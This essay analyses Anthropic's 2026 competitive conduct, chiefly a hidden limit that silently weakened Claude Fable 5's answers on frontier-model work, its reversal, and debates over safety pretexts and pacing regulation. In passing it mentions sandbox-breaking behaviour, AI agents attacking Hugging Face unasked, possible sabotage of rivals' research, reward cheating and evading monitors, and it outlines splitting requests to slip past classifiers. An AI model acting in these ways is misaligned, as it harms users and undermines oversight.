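Being outside the top tier of access can matter a lot to a security company. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's tests on 1,829 published software flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards switched off, found 81.3 per cent. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found had been missed by every other frontier model it tried. Anthropic chose which of these results to publish, and a firm without access might do better with a mixture of other models. Even so, a company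 would find it hard to sell a scanner that misses a sixth of the bugs its competitor's scanner finds.

A developer could use the same structure against AI rivals by giving research help to laboratories it trusts and a weaker model to the rest. Anthropic has not created such a tier. According to its help pages, security and biology teams can apply for fuller access when a safeguard blocks legitimate work, but people who build frontier models can only report mistaken blocks.

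### Competing with customers

Most companies that build on a frontier model make an application, such as a code editor or a design tool, and pay the developer for every request. If the developer launches a similar application, it pays only what the computing costs, can plan the product around a model that its customers haven't yet seen, and knows which uses are growing fastest.

Programming tools were the first big case. Cursor, a code editor, grew quickly by offering its users Claude and other companies' models. In 2025 Anthropic launched its own coding tool, Claude Code, and sold it through flat-rate subscriptions, while Cursor had to pay for Claude by the token. Cursor could not easily drop Claude without making its product worse. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, its Fable 5 model scored 72.9 per cent on Cursor's own benchmark of real coding tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 64.3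 per cent. Cursor had begun to protect itself in 2025 by training a coding model, Composer, so it now competed with Anthropic in models as well as coding tools.

In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the direct access to Claude that it gave Windsurf, a similar tool, with less than a week's notice. The cut followed reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for the company to be selling Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf still had Google's and OpenAI's models, but many programmers preferred Claude. Anthropic restored access after Cognition bought Windsurf in July.

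Figma, which makes software for designing apps and websites, built features on Claude. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Design, a tool for some of the same work. Mike Krieger, a senior Anthropic executive, had left Figma's board shortly before. Figma can also buy models from other suppliers, so its main risk is competition from a company that can use Claude at cost.

Anthropic's Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests patches, runs on a model that competing firms can't freely rent. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it limited direct access to vetted users but made Claude Security, which the model powers, available to every Enterprise customer. Help Net Security reports the same arrangement for Mythos 5.2. A start-up selling a rival scanner therefore has to pass Anthropic's vetting before it can build on the same model.

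Anthropic has a safety reason to offer a product instead of the model itself. A product that finds flaws in a customer's own code and leaves the patches for a person to review is harder to use for attacks. The approach still gives Anthropic a competitive advantage, and it fits the prediction that developers would sell what their best models make and keep the models to themselves.

None of this slows OpenAI or Google much. It affects smaller companies, including those that might grow into model developers, as Cursor was starting to. A tool with millions of users brings in revenue and shows which answers people accept, and a company can use both to train better models. If the leader takes over the application, the newcomer loses both. The leader also takes a risk, since customers it alarms have a reason to spread their spending among other suppliers.

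### Claude Fable 5's hidden limit

Most of the safeguards Anthropic added to Fable 5 for its release on 9 June 2026 were classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for forbidden uses. Anthropic's launch post described classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. This fallback happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

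The post did not mention a fourth limit, on AI development itself, which Anthropic disclosed in one passage of a 319-page system card. The programmer Jonathon Ready drew attention to the passage, and *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quoted it at length. The limit applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM [large language model] development". Anthropic's three examples were pretraining pipelines, the software that prepares enormous amounts of text and feeds it into a training run; distributed training infrastructure, which splits one run across thousands of chips and keeps them in step; and the design of machine-learning accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. Few organisations do any of this on a large scale.

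Fable 5 would not hand these requests to another model. It would answer them itself, less well, and the user would not know. Anthropic named three methods it could use:

- Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, for example by adding an instruction that the user can't see.
- A steering vector is a pattern of numbers that the developer adds to the model's internal activity while it runs, which pushes its behaviour in a chosen direction.
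- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra or selected parameters and leaves the rest of the model alone, so the developer can switch in a version that is worse at one kind of task.

Anthropic did not say which of these measures it used for which requests. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes another sentence from the card, which says the company expected the measures to change little about the model beyond making it less useful for developing frontier models, and that Claude would "still respond helpfully". A customer would therefore receive what looked like an ordinary answer.

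In the revised system card, Anthropic reports that early prototypes of these methods caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in Mythos 5. The company tracks distress in case models have interests of their own. The version it launched did not increase the model's measured distress.

Anthropic estimates that the limit would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1 per cent of organisations, and they used Claude as much as the average customer, the limit would affect nearly a third of their requests. Companies that build models probably use Claude far more than average, so the true share would be lower, but it could still be large for a particular engineering team.

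The reaction began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, a Fortune report (Goldman, 2026), describes objections from open-source researchers and from AI safety specialists who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert called the covert loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, described the policy as "secret sabotage". Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's own effort to build an AI scientist, warned that medical researchers who use AI would get worse help with the AI part of their work. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would keep using the model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere.

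Secrecy drew the most widespread anger. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted Anthropic's right to run the cybersecurity and biology filters, which notify users when triggered, but identified the hidden limit as the damaging part. A user who gets a poor answer from an ordinary model can blame a hard question or a vague prompt. Once a developer has said that it sometimes weakens answers on purpose, every customer doing machine-learning work also has to wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate, even though the limit never affected the great majority of them.

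Anthropic changed course the next day. Goldman's report, first published on 10 June, quotes the company's apology: "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right". The company's developer account then announced, in a post that Willison quotes, that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 from that week, as cybersecurity and biology requests already did. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. Fortune (2026) also noted that the critics had got only part of what they had asked for.

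On 11 June Anthropic published a revised system card and listed the changes at the front. The new text covers the same three kinds of work. In the Claude apps, a flagged request goes to the latest Opus model and the user gets a notice. Companies that connect their own software to Claude receive a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up an automatic fallback. The 0.03 per cent estimate no longer appears. Anthropic kept its explanation that it feared speeding up developers that might lack comparable safeguards, and added that it was uncertain how serious this danger was.

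The new version had barely been in use when the Commerce Department's directive led Anthropic to withdraw the model. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* dates the suspension to 12 June. The directive concerned export controls, not this dispute. Anthropic later restored access.

### Which Claude models have the limit now

The limit came back with Fable 5, and Anthropic has since extended it to one of its cheaper models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that also covers Fable 5.1, describes "a narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks" on which both models fall back to an Opus model. The examples are distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design, and kernel development for certain non-standard chips. A kernel here is a small, highly tuned program that performs one basic calculation on a particular chip. Pretraining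 pipelines are no longer among the examples, though the list may not be complete. The limit on kernel development probably matters most to developers who can't buy the usual chips or are trying to avoid paying for them.

| Model | Limit on frontier model development | What happens to a flagged request |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, at launch on 9 June | Yes, hidden | Fable 5 gives a weakened answer |
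| Fable 5, since the change | Yes, visible | An Opus model answers |
| Fable 5.1 | Yes, visible | An Opus model answers |
| Opus 5 | No | Opus 5 answers as usual |
| Opus 5.5 | Yes, visible | Opus 5 answers |
| Fable 5.2 | Unclear | Unclear |

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 has no such limit, while the stronger Opus 5.5 has classifiers similar to Fable's. When they flag a request, Opus 5 takes over. Anthropic therefore seems to base its limits on capability, restricting models above a certain level and leaving the one just below available for building competitors, even though its terms forbid that use.

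It is unclear whether Anthropic has kept the limit for Fable 5.2. The product page names only cybersecurity and biology safeguards, but the launch post for Fable 5 also left out the limit when it was certainly in force. In late November, *Refusals and fallback* described a refusal category for frontier model development, but its list of models did not yet include Fable 5.2.

That guide says the category covers requests that could help develop competing models, which the commercial terms restrict. In the system card, Anthropic presented the limit mainly as a precaution against speeding up unsafe developers. One classifier can serve both purposes, and the guide says harmless machine-learning work can also trigger it. This happened when Anthropic ran Opus 5.5 on standard benchmarks. The safeguards sent some tasks to Opus 5, including tasks flagged as frontier model development, which the company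 thinks lowered the scores.

A block can affect more than the request that triggered it. In the Claude apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the same safeguard may trigger again if the original request is still in the conversation. For companies that use the automatic fallback, Anthropic's servers send later requests in that conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. An agent that works for hours on a training system could lose the stronger model for ordinary steps as well. Anthropic also charges for requests refused under this category, even when the model has produced nothing, to discourage people from probing the classifiers at scale. Anthropic says false alarms are rare enough to justify this.

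### How much the limit can slow a rival

The limit mattered most in June 2026, when no other public model matched Fable 5. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, Fable 5 scored 29.3 per cent, Opus 4.8 scored 13.4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 5.7. A rival that lost Fable 5 for a difficult programming task therefore had a much weaker substitute. The gap was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line. There the unrestricted model scored 88.0 per cent, against 82.7 for Opus 4.8 and 83.4 for GPT-5.5. Anthropic reported all these scores, and none of the tests directly measures performance on the blocked work.

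This advantage did not last long. By 1 September, twelve weeks after the launch, Anthropic was selling Opus 5, which its *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes as close to Fable 5 at half the price. Opus 5 has no limit on model development, so a company that Anthropic had blocked from using Fable 5 could get nearly the same help from Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra became another option that month. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent on FrontierCode 2.0, ahead of Opus 5.5 at 45.5, Astra at 42.8 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1. Even if Fable 5.2 has the limit, a rival can use models that are only a few points behind, unless OpenAI and Google block such requests too.

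Suppose, for a rough estimate, that a tenth of a rival's research labour goes into the blocked kinds of work, and that this work takes twice as long with the fallback model as with Fable. The same results then need 1.1 times the labour. Under Greenblatt's formula, in which progress depends on labour to the power of 0.55, the rival's research slows by about 5 per cent, a loss of less than three weeks a year. If the blocked work were four tenths of the total, the slowdown would be about 17 per cent, or two months a year. Both figures assume that the rival can find no better substitute, and doubling the time is a pessimistic assumption given the scores above. The limit also doesn't affect ordinary programming, which makes up most of a developer's code.

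A determined team could reduce the loss further by breaking a large design into small questions that look like general programming, and asking the restricted model only those that don't reveal the purpose. This takes time and carries some risk of losing the account. It would also be hard to do with an agent working on the whole project, since Anthropic's classifiers check the files the model reads as well as the request.

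The hidden version could have done more damage than the visible one. A team that sees a notice can quickly send the task to another model. Without the notice, it might follow weak advice on how to divide a training run among its chips and waste days of computing before finding the cause. But Anthropic had disclosed the limit in its system card, and large developers test code before they rely on it and often compare several models on the same task. The teams most likely to be misled were smaller ones that relied on a single model.

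OpenAI and Google have their own strong models, so the limit mainly affects start-ups. A start-up can change supplier if only Anthropic has such a limit, but if all the leading American developers had one, it would have to use their older models or an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Based on that model's lag in early December, a start-up that could afford to run it would be about three months behind on the blocked tasks. That gap would widen if open-weight developers fell further behind or stopped publishing their models.

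## Is withholding help from rivals a safety measure?

Anthropic's main reason for limiting Claude's help with frontier model development is that speeding up other developers could be dangerous. The limit also protects Anthropic's lead, so many critics suspect that safety is a pretext. The dispute matters beyond Fable 5, because any company with the best model could give the same reason for keeping it from rivals.

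### The case for withholding help

Anthropic described the danger in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, four months before it released Fable 5. The report mostly assesses how Claude itself could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, but one short section covers an indirect risk. Even if Anthropic makes its own models safe, its work may help other companies build equally powerful models sooner, "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Rivals could distil Claude, study it to work out which methods succeed, or obtain leaked secrets. Anthropic's commercial success could also attract investment to AI, and its large orders for computing power could lead suppliers to build more.

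This list did not include customers who use Claude to build their own models, but by June Anthropic saw this use as a danger too. The original system card for Fable 5, which Interconnects quotes, justified the limit by "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". A model that speeds up research at Anthropic could do the same for a company that takes fewer precautions. Anthropic's terms forbid this use, but such a company may also ignore them.

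Anthropic believes it can do more good by staying at the frontier. In the risk report, it argues that a leading company can make safety techniques practical enough for others to adopt, and that building some of the most capable models gives it credibility with policymakers. It adds that it doesn't want to preserve its position "at all costs". The same month, it withdrew a promise to stop development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as Shapero (2026) reported in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*.

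According to *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a leading account of how AI could go well is that a safety-focused company gains a real lead and uses it to slow down and do safety work as it gets close to automating AI research. On this view, the company shouldn't give its rivals its best tools, because it would have no time to spare for safety work if they were right behind it.

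Anthropic also argues in the system card that the limit improves safety by giving other frontier developers less reason to use Fable 5 for important research. If Claude had harmful goals, it could sabotage that research, and Anthropic can't monitor it nearly as well at those companies as in its own offices. But Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, the same underlying model, behaved better in its tests than other companies' models. A developer that stops using Claude will probably use one of those instead, so by Anthropic's own assessment the risk of sabotage could rise.

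Other defenders don't rely on safety. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has legitimate reasons not to want anyone else to build frontier models with Fable 5, whether it is worried about safety, competition or both. He also points out that Anthropic was never going to sell the unrestricted model to everyone. The realistic alternative for customers was Opus 4.8, which they could still use on the same terms as before. The machine-learning researcher François Fleuret argued that a for-profit company owes its rivals no help. These arguments may show that Anthropic was entitled to impose the limit, but not that the limit makes anyone safer.

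### The critics' arguments

Jeremy Howard argues that the limit can't slow the frontier if the company with the best model exempts itself. Instead, in words Goldman quotes, "the AI frontier advances, & power imbalance increases". *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Howard proposed the opposite rule, under which the company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work and everyone else would have access to it. Howard doesn't want to slow AI progress himself, but he is accusing Anthropic of inconsistency. In a part of his thread that Willison reproduces, he says that self-improving AI should be as open and democratic as possible, and that his rule is for companies that say they want a slowdown.

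Dean Ball was more concerned about what the policy would do to the reputation of AI safety. According to Goldman, he wrote that it greatly strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". The policy could have this effect even if Anthropic's motives were pure. People who already suspect that safety rules serve the leading companies can now cite it as an example when they oppose rules that have nothing to do with Anthropic. By Mowshowitz's account, Ball still accepted that releasing such models safely would require new measures, such as keeping customers' data for 30 days.

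Nathan Lambert builds open models, so the limit affects his work. In Interconnects, he argues that people who study AI and spread knowledge of it outside a few companies help keep it safe. He thinks their work matters out of proportion to their share of Claude's traffic, which may be very small. Behnam Neyshabur argued more broadly on X that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific progress and is bad for humanity on balance.

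Andrew Ng, who formerly led the Google Brain research team, objected that businesses can't build on a platform whose owner suddenly changes the rules. He asked readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding people to use its tools to write competing software, or Google forbidding searches that would help someone build a search engine. He also noted that Anthropic had benefited from open research, including the paper in which Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Non-compete terms are common in AI, as Anthropic pointed out in its defence, but enforcing one through the model itself, as Anthropic did in June, was new. Customers soon lost access to the whole model because of the Commerce Department's directive, which was a larger example of the unreliability Ng had objected to.

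Anthropic allows itself to use its best model for some work that it won't help anyone else do, and its safety argument has to justify that difference. The AI researcher Will Brown read the policy as a statement that nobody except Anthropic can be trusted with AI research. Anthropic has never said that, and its limit covers only a few kinds of work.

### Secrecy and the limit itself

After the backlash in June, Anthropic's developer account explained why the company had hidden the limit (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Someone who is notified of each blocked request can reword it until it passes, so a visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said that it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release Fable 5 sooner with very few false alarms. This makes sense, but it doesn't explain why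 Anthropic made its cybersecurity and biology safeguards visible, since attackers can test those in the same way.

Mowshowitz accepts the limit but thought Anthropic should never have hidden it. He argued that a hidden limit on 0.03 per cent of traffic would do far more harm than a visible limit on ten times as many requests if it made people suspicious of the answers to 3 per cent of their questions. Secrecy would also have kept customers from noticing and reporting mistakes. Anthropic could have widened the limit later, and users would have noticed only that the model seemed worse.

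The reversal answered these objections. Lambert had asked why Anthropic didn't use a classifier to send AI research requests to a weaker model, and Anthropic now does so for the kinds of work it restricts. However, the reversal probably broadened the limit. An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers, so some researchers who would never have triggered the hidden limit may lose Fable 5's help under the visible one.

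The reversal did not resolve the other objections. Howard's and Brown's complaints would be the same if Anthropic had announced the limit prominently. Lambert can now tell when he is getting a weaker model, but he still can't use the best one for the restricted parts of his work. Ng's developers know the rules, but Anthropic can change them again.

Anthropic also defended the remaining limit by citing its terms of service and national security. Its spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the United States and its allies had an advantage in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that the safeguards would stop Claude from eroding that advantage, for example by "optimizing chips developed by those adversaries". The February report had given a different reason, that other developers might lack adequate safeguards. The three reasons don't justify the same limit, because an American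 company with excellent safeguards could violate the terms of service without endangering national security or building a dangerous model.

### Whether the argument also applies to Anthropic

Anthropic explains the limit by citing worries about both the overall pace of AI and careless developers. If the problem is the overall pace, Anthropic should limit its own use, because it helps set that pace. If the problem is carelessness, Anthropic should help any rival that takes enough care. The limit restricts every other company and exempts Anthropic, which makes sense for safety only if Anthropic is more careful than the companies it slows or can't tell which of them are careful.

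Anthropic is not sure that a faster pace is worse, and it lists reasons on both sides in a footnote to the risk report. Slower progress would give researchers longer to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous, and would give society more time to adapt and regulate. Faster progress might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian governments. Advanced AI might also arrive while training methods still resemble today's, which Anthropic thinks are less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals, and before computing power becomes so plentiful that progress gets even faster. Anthropic's argument for the limit therefore depends mainly on who would be going faster.

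An example with invented numbers shows what each side wants to slow. Suppose that, without AI, a careful leader would take 12 months to reach a dangerous ability and a less careful rival would take 16. With its private model, the leader works 1.9 times as fast as it would without AI. The rival works 1.5 times as fast, or 1.6 times if it can use the leader's model. Under Howard's rule, the leader has to use older models and also works 1.5 times as fast.

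| Policy | Leader reaches the ability after | Rival reaches it after |
|---|---|---|
| Leader sells full access and uses the model itself | 6.3 months | 10.0 months |
| Leader withholds the model and uses it itself | 6.3 months | 10.7 months |
| Howard's rule | 8.0 months | 10.0 months |

Withholding the model delays the rival by about three weeks and has no effect on the leader. Howard's rule delays the leader by about seven weeks, so it does more to postpone the first dangerous model, but it also halves the gap between the two companies, from more than four months to two months. People who think the first dangerous model is the main threat should therefore prefer Howard's rule, while those who trust the leader and fear the rival should prefer withholding, provided the leader spends the extra time on safety.

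Howard went too far when he wrote that under his rule the frontier "doesn't advance" by definition. The leader could keep working with other models, and a rival could use the leader's model to overtake the leader. The rule would then apply to the new leader, and companies would argue over which test decides the ranking. Outsiders would also struggle to check that a company was not using its own model.

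Anthropic's best reply is its argument against pausing alone. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes its June statement that a slowdown would probably be good "if it were possible to effectively slow the development of this technology". The Center for AI Safety also describes Anthropic's call for an option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. A company could sincerely want everyone to slow down while refusing to do so alone. However, the argument works better against a complete halt than against smaller steps. For example, Anthropic could use its strongest internal model for safety research immediately, but for capability research only once a rival had a comparable model. It would then stay at the frontier without using its best model to pull further ahead.

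So far Anthropic has used its models mainly to go faster. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, and METR published no sign that the company was deliberately slowing down. This doesn't refute the hope for a careful leader, because that plan calls for slowing down near the point where AI can automate AI research. Anthropic said in November that it expected future models to reach its threshold for speeding up that research, so there will soon be better evidence of whether it would spend its lead on safety.

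### Careful rivals and careless ones

The limit applies even to careful rivals, although Anthropic vets organisations for fuller access to its models' cybersecurity and biology abilities. If Anthropic can trust Google with a model that finds ways to break into operating systems, general distrust of Google can't be its reason for refusing to help with model development.

One practical defence of withholding help is that Anthropic can check that a security team protects a hospital or a browser, but would have trouble judging the safety of a model that a rival hasn't built yet. A company that qualified this year could also relax its standards later. Judging competitors is awkward too, and they might not want to submit their plans. But Anthropic could start from its recommendations for the whole industry in the risk report, such as protection strong enough that even well-resourced attackers would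 be unlikely to steal and misuse a model with certain weapons abilities. Anthropic could offer fuller access to developers that met those standards and let an independent body verify that they had.

It is also unclear how much the limit slows careless developers. Anthropic's terms already barred rivals from using Claude to build competing models, so in principle the limit changes nothing for those that comply. It mainly affects those that break the terms, and Anthropic is right that a contract alone would not stop them. But a developer that breaks a non-compete clause is not necessarily careless about safety. A university group training a harmless open model may breach the clause without noticing, while a reckless company with strong models of its own may have no need to breach it.

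The companies most determined to evade the limit are the most likely to succeed. The delay it causes also caps the safety benefit, and for many rivals that delay is probably only weeks a year.

Restrictions may even encourage the developers that Anthropic wants to slow. Ng compared them to American limits on chip exports, which he says led China to work much harder on its own semiconductors. He expects companies and governments that have seen others lose access to invest more in alternatives, including open models. Lambert reports in Interconnects that Anthropic's actions had given his colleagues who build open models a common motivation. Neither has measured the effect, and both want more open models. The Commerce Department's directive affected far more users and probably alarmed foreign governments more than Anthropic's actions did. But under Anthropic's safety argument, it is harmful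 for less careful developers to invest more, so the reaction to a restriction could easily outweigh the benefit of a small delay.

The national security reason fits the limit on kernel development better, since a Chinese company without the best American chips might need that help. Classifiers help here because a foreign company that disguises its identity still can't easily hide what it wants the model to do. But the limit also blocks American start-ups that want to compete with the dominant chipmakers. If the aim is to keep the United States ahead, hindering American developers partly defeats it. Anthropic's footnote counts the lead of democracies as a possible benefit of faster progress.

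### What a purely commercial policy would look like

A company that cared only about profit might also have kept the limit narrow. Programmers are among Anthropic's most important customers, and refusing ordinary coding help to everyone who might work for a rival would drive many of them away. A profit-seeking company would restrict a few tasks that matter a great deal to competitors and very little to everyone else, which is close to what Anthropic did. The limit's narrow scope is therefore good for customers but is weak evidence about Anthropic's motive.

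Some details fit a commercial motive better than a safety one. In one heading of the revised system card, Anthropic calls the measures "competitive use safeguards". That may only refer to the clause the measures enforce, but a company thinking mainly about unsafe developers would probably have chosen a different name. Anthropic also sold Opus 5 without the limit, although it described the model as close to Fable 5. If Fable 5's help was dangerous enough to restrict in June, nearly the same help should have been a concern a few months later.

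Anthropic's risk report separates the risk its own models add from the total risk posed by all developers. If other companies had already offered comparable help, unrestricted access to Opus 5 would have added little risk. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out only after Opus 5, so this explains at most part of the decision.

Other details are harder to explain by commercial motives. Anthropic disclosed the limit in its system card, even though customers would have struggled to detect a model that was still trying to help but doing slightly worse. Fear of a leak could also explain the disclosure. Anthropic kept a limit on Fable 5.1 and added one to Opus 5.5 after competitors had released strong models, when a block was more likely to send a customer elsewhere. It also withheld Mythos Preview from general sale for months, which gave up revenue and, Amodei believes, lost the company part of its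 lead. Safety evidently has some influence on what Anthropic sells.

Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* raises a question that cynics ask about that decision: why did Anthropic release Fable 5 at all if the underlying model was so dangerous? For cyberattacks and biology, Anthropic can answer that its classifiers block the dangerous uses. It has no equally good answer for acceleration. Anthropic said in February that rivals can learn from a model by studying it and that commercial success draws money into the whole field, and its classifiers prevent neither. A company that wanted above all to avoid speeding up others would have kept Fable 5 private. Anthropic instead accepted some acceleration in return for revenue and a place at the frontier, which it says it needs to do good.

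Anthropic's conduct fits a company that believes it is safer than its rivals and also wants to beat them. If Anthropic sincerely believes this, it doesn't have to choose between safety and profit when deciding whether to withhold a model, because both are reasons to keep it from competitors. It would probably have acted in much the same way if its leaders had cared only about profit and used safety to explain the decision. People at the company also have different reasons for supporting the policy, so even a truthful statement from one of them would not establish the company's motive.

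A developer's motives are easier to judge when safety and profit conflict. For example, Anthropic could publish the conditions under which a competitor would qualify for unrestricted help, and then give that help to one that met them. Anthropic would give up part of its lead by doing this, so it would be much better evidence of a safety motive than another refusal.

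## Would the rules that leading developers ask for lock in their lead?

A company can also accept a burden for the sake of safety by asking for laws that bind both it and its rivals. Leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI have done this several times since June 2026, calling for outside tests, waiting periods and shared limits on how far models may advance. Critics suspect that such rules would burden the leading companies less than those trying to catch up. Whether the critics are right depends on the type of rule and which companies it covers.

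### What Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed

Until 2026 Anthropic mainly supported transparency laws, which make developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in June with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposes regulating AI somewhat as governments regulate aircraft. A qualified outside body, either the government or a private organisation it authorised, would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed.

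Anthropic published a more detailed framework alongside the essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework covers only companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to publish a risk report every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days and hire at least one independent evaluator.

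By September Amodei also wanted pacing, meaning deliberate limits on how fast frontier capabilities grow. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for this because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Under the plan, each frontier developer would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei says this would need government support because competition law makes some of the coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators that access.

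In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation on 30 November. The most specific would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a more advanced one, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait that exempts safety research, and has moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January.

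OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of limit on 22 November. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) recommends that developers compare their models by perplexity, which carries the same information as pretraining loss and is better when lower. Developers would commit not to go below a common perplexity limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Pachocki did not specify the first limit, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

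Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's loss figures but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit because it misses the gains from post-training. According to figures in ITHome, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, while o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3. Kaplan also warns that developers would learn to manipulate their loss figures, or would rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to cheat when the rewards are flawed. He prefers to combine several measures, including capability tests after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, resident outside auditors, and a delay before a developer uses a frontier model to build its successor.

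### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that the rules serve the companies instead of the public. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, applied the idea to Amodei's September essay and wrote that the word "frontier" in this context "functions like a moat". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected that Amodei proposed to set the pace of a race Anthropic was winning. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argued that incumbents write rules suited to companies that can afford armies of lawyers and then shut others out.

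Amodei believes Anthropic can improve the industry most by leading it. That gives the critics some support, because it is a sincere reason for him to prefer rules that leave Anthropic in first place.

The usual reply is that small companies are exempt and the leader bears the strictest duties. For example, a waiting period for models that advance the frontier would not apply to a start-up whose model is a year behind. Large incumbents also often ask for a single national standard and protection from liability in return for accepting regulation, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposes both. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and that obeying the federal law should not shield a company from lawsuits.

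Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) makes the more personal accusation that the evaluators and auditors would come from a network of institutions tied to Anthropic, its investors and the effective altruism movement. Shared funding and friendships are a reasonable worry in any small field where most of the experts know each other. But METR, which Amodei names as a possible evaluator, has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk report. Amodei's proposal would also allow a government agency to do the testing.

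Critics find better evidence in how little the leader has given up so far. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining, so nobody can check the delay. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its October filing. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines, though index funds were also due to buy them that day. Anthropic also warned in the filing that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as Mowshowitz quotes it in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

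Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A real six-week delay would erase half of a three-month lead. The loss is smaller if researchers spend the six weeks improving the methods they will use in January.

Other critics think the proposals are too weak to constrain any developer. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI, said that AI too powerful for people to control should be illegal, according to Common Dreams. Mowshowitz supports the proposed audits but doubts they would be strong enough. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law while keeping its real policy in another document. Weak audits would burden newcomers with paperwork without making the leaders safer, which is the outcome critics of regulatory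 capture fear most.

### A rival six months behind

These proposals contain three kinds of rule, and each would affect a follower differently. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a follower is six months behind the leader, both advance at today's pace, and a rule then applies for a year.

| Rule | Gap after a year |
|---|---|
| No rule | 6 months of progress |
| Ceiling at the leader's present level | None, from the sixth month onwards |
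| Both companies limited to half today's pace | 6 months of progress, which now takes 12 months to cover |
| Only the leader limited to half today's pace | None |
| Yearly audit costing $50 million | About 6.5 months of progress |

The ceiling helps the rival most, because the leader has to wait while the rival catches up. An equal speed limit keeps the companies in the same order and doubles the calendar time between them. It can also leave the rival worse off than no rule would, because a rival that may not grow faster than the leader gains nothing from learning from the leader's work.

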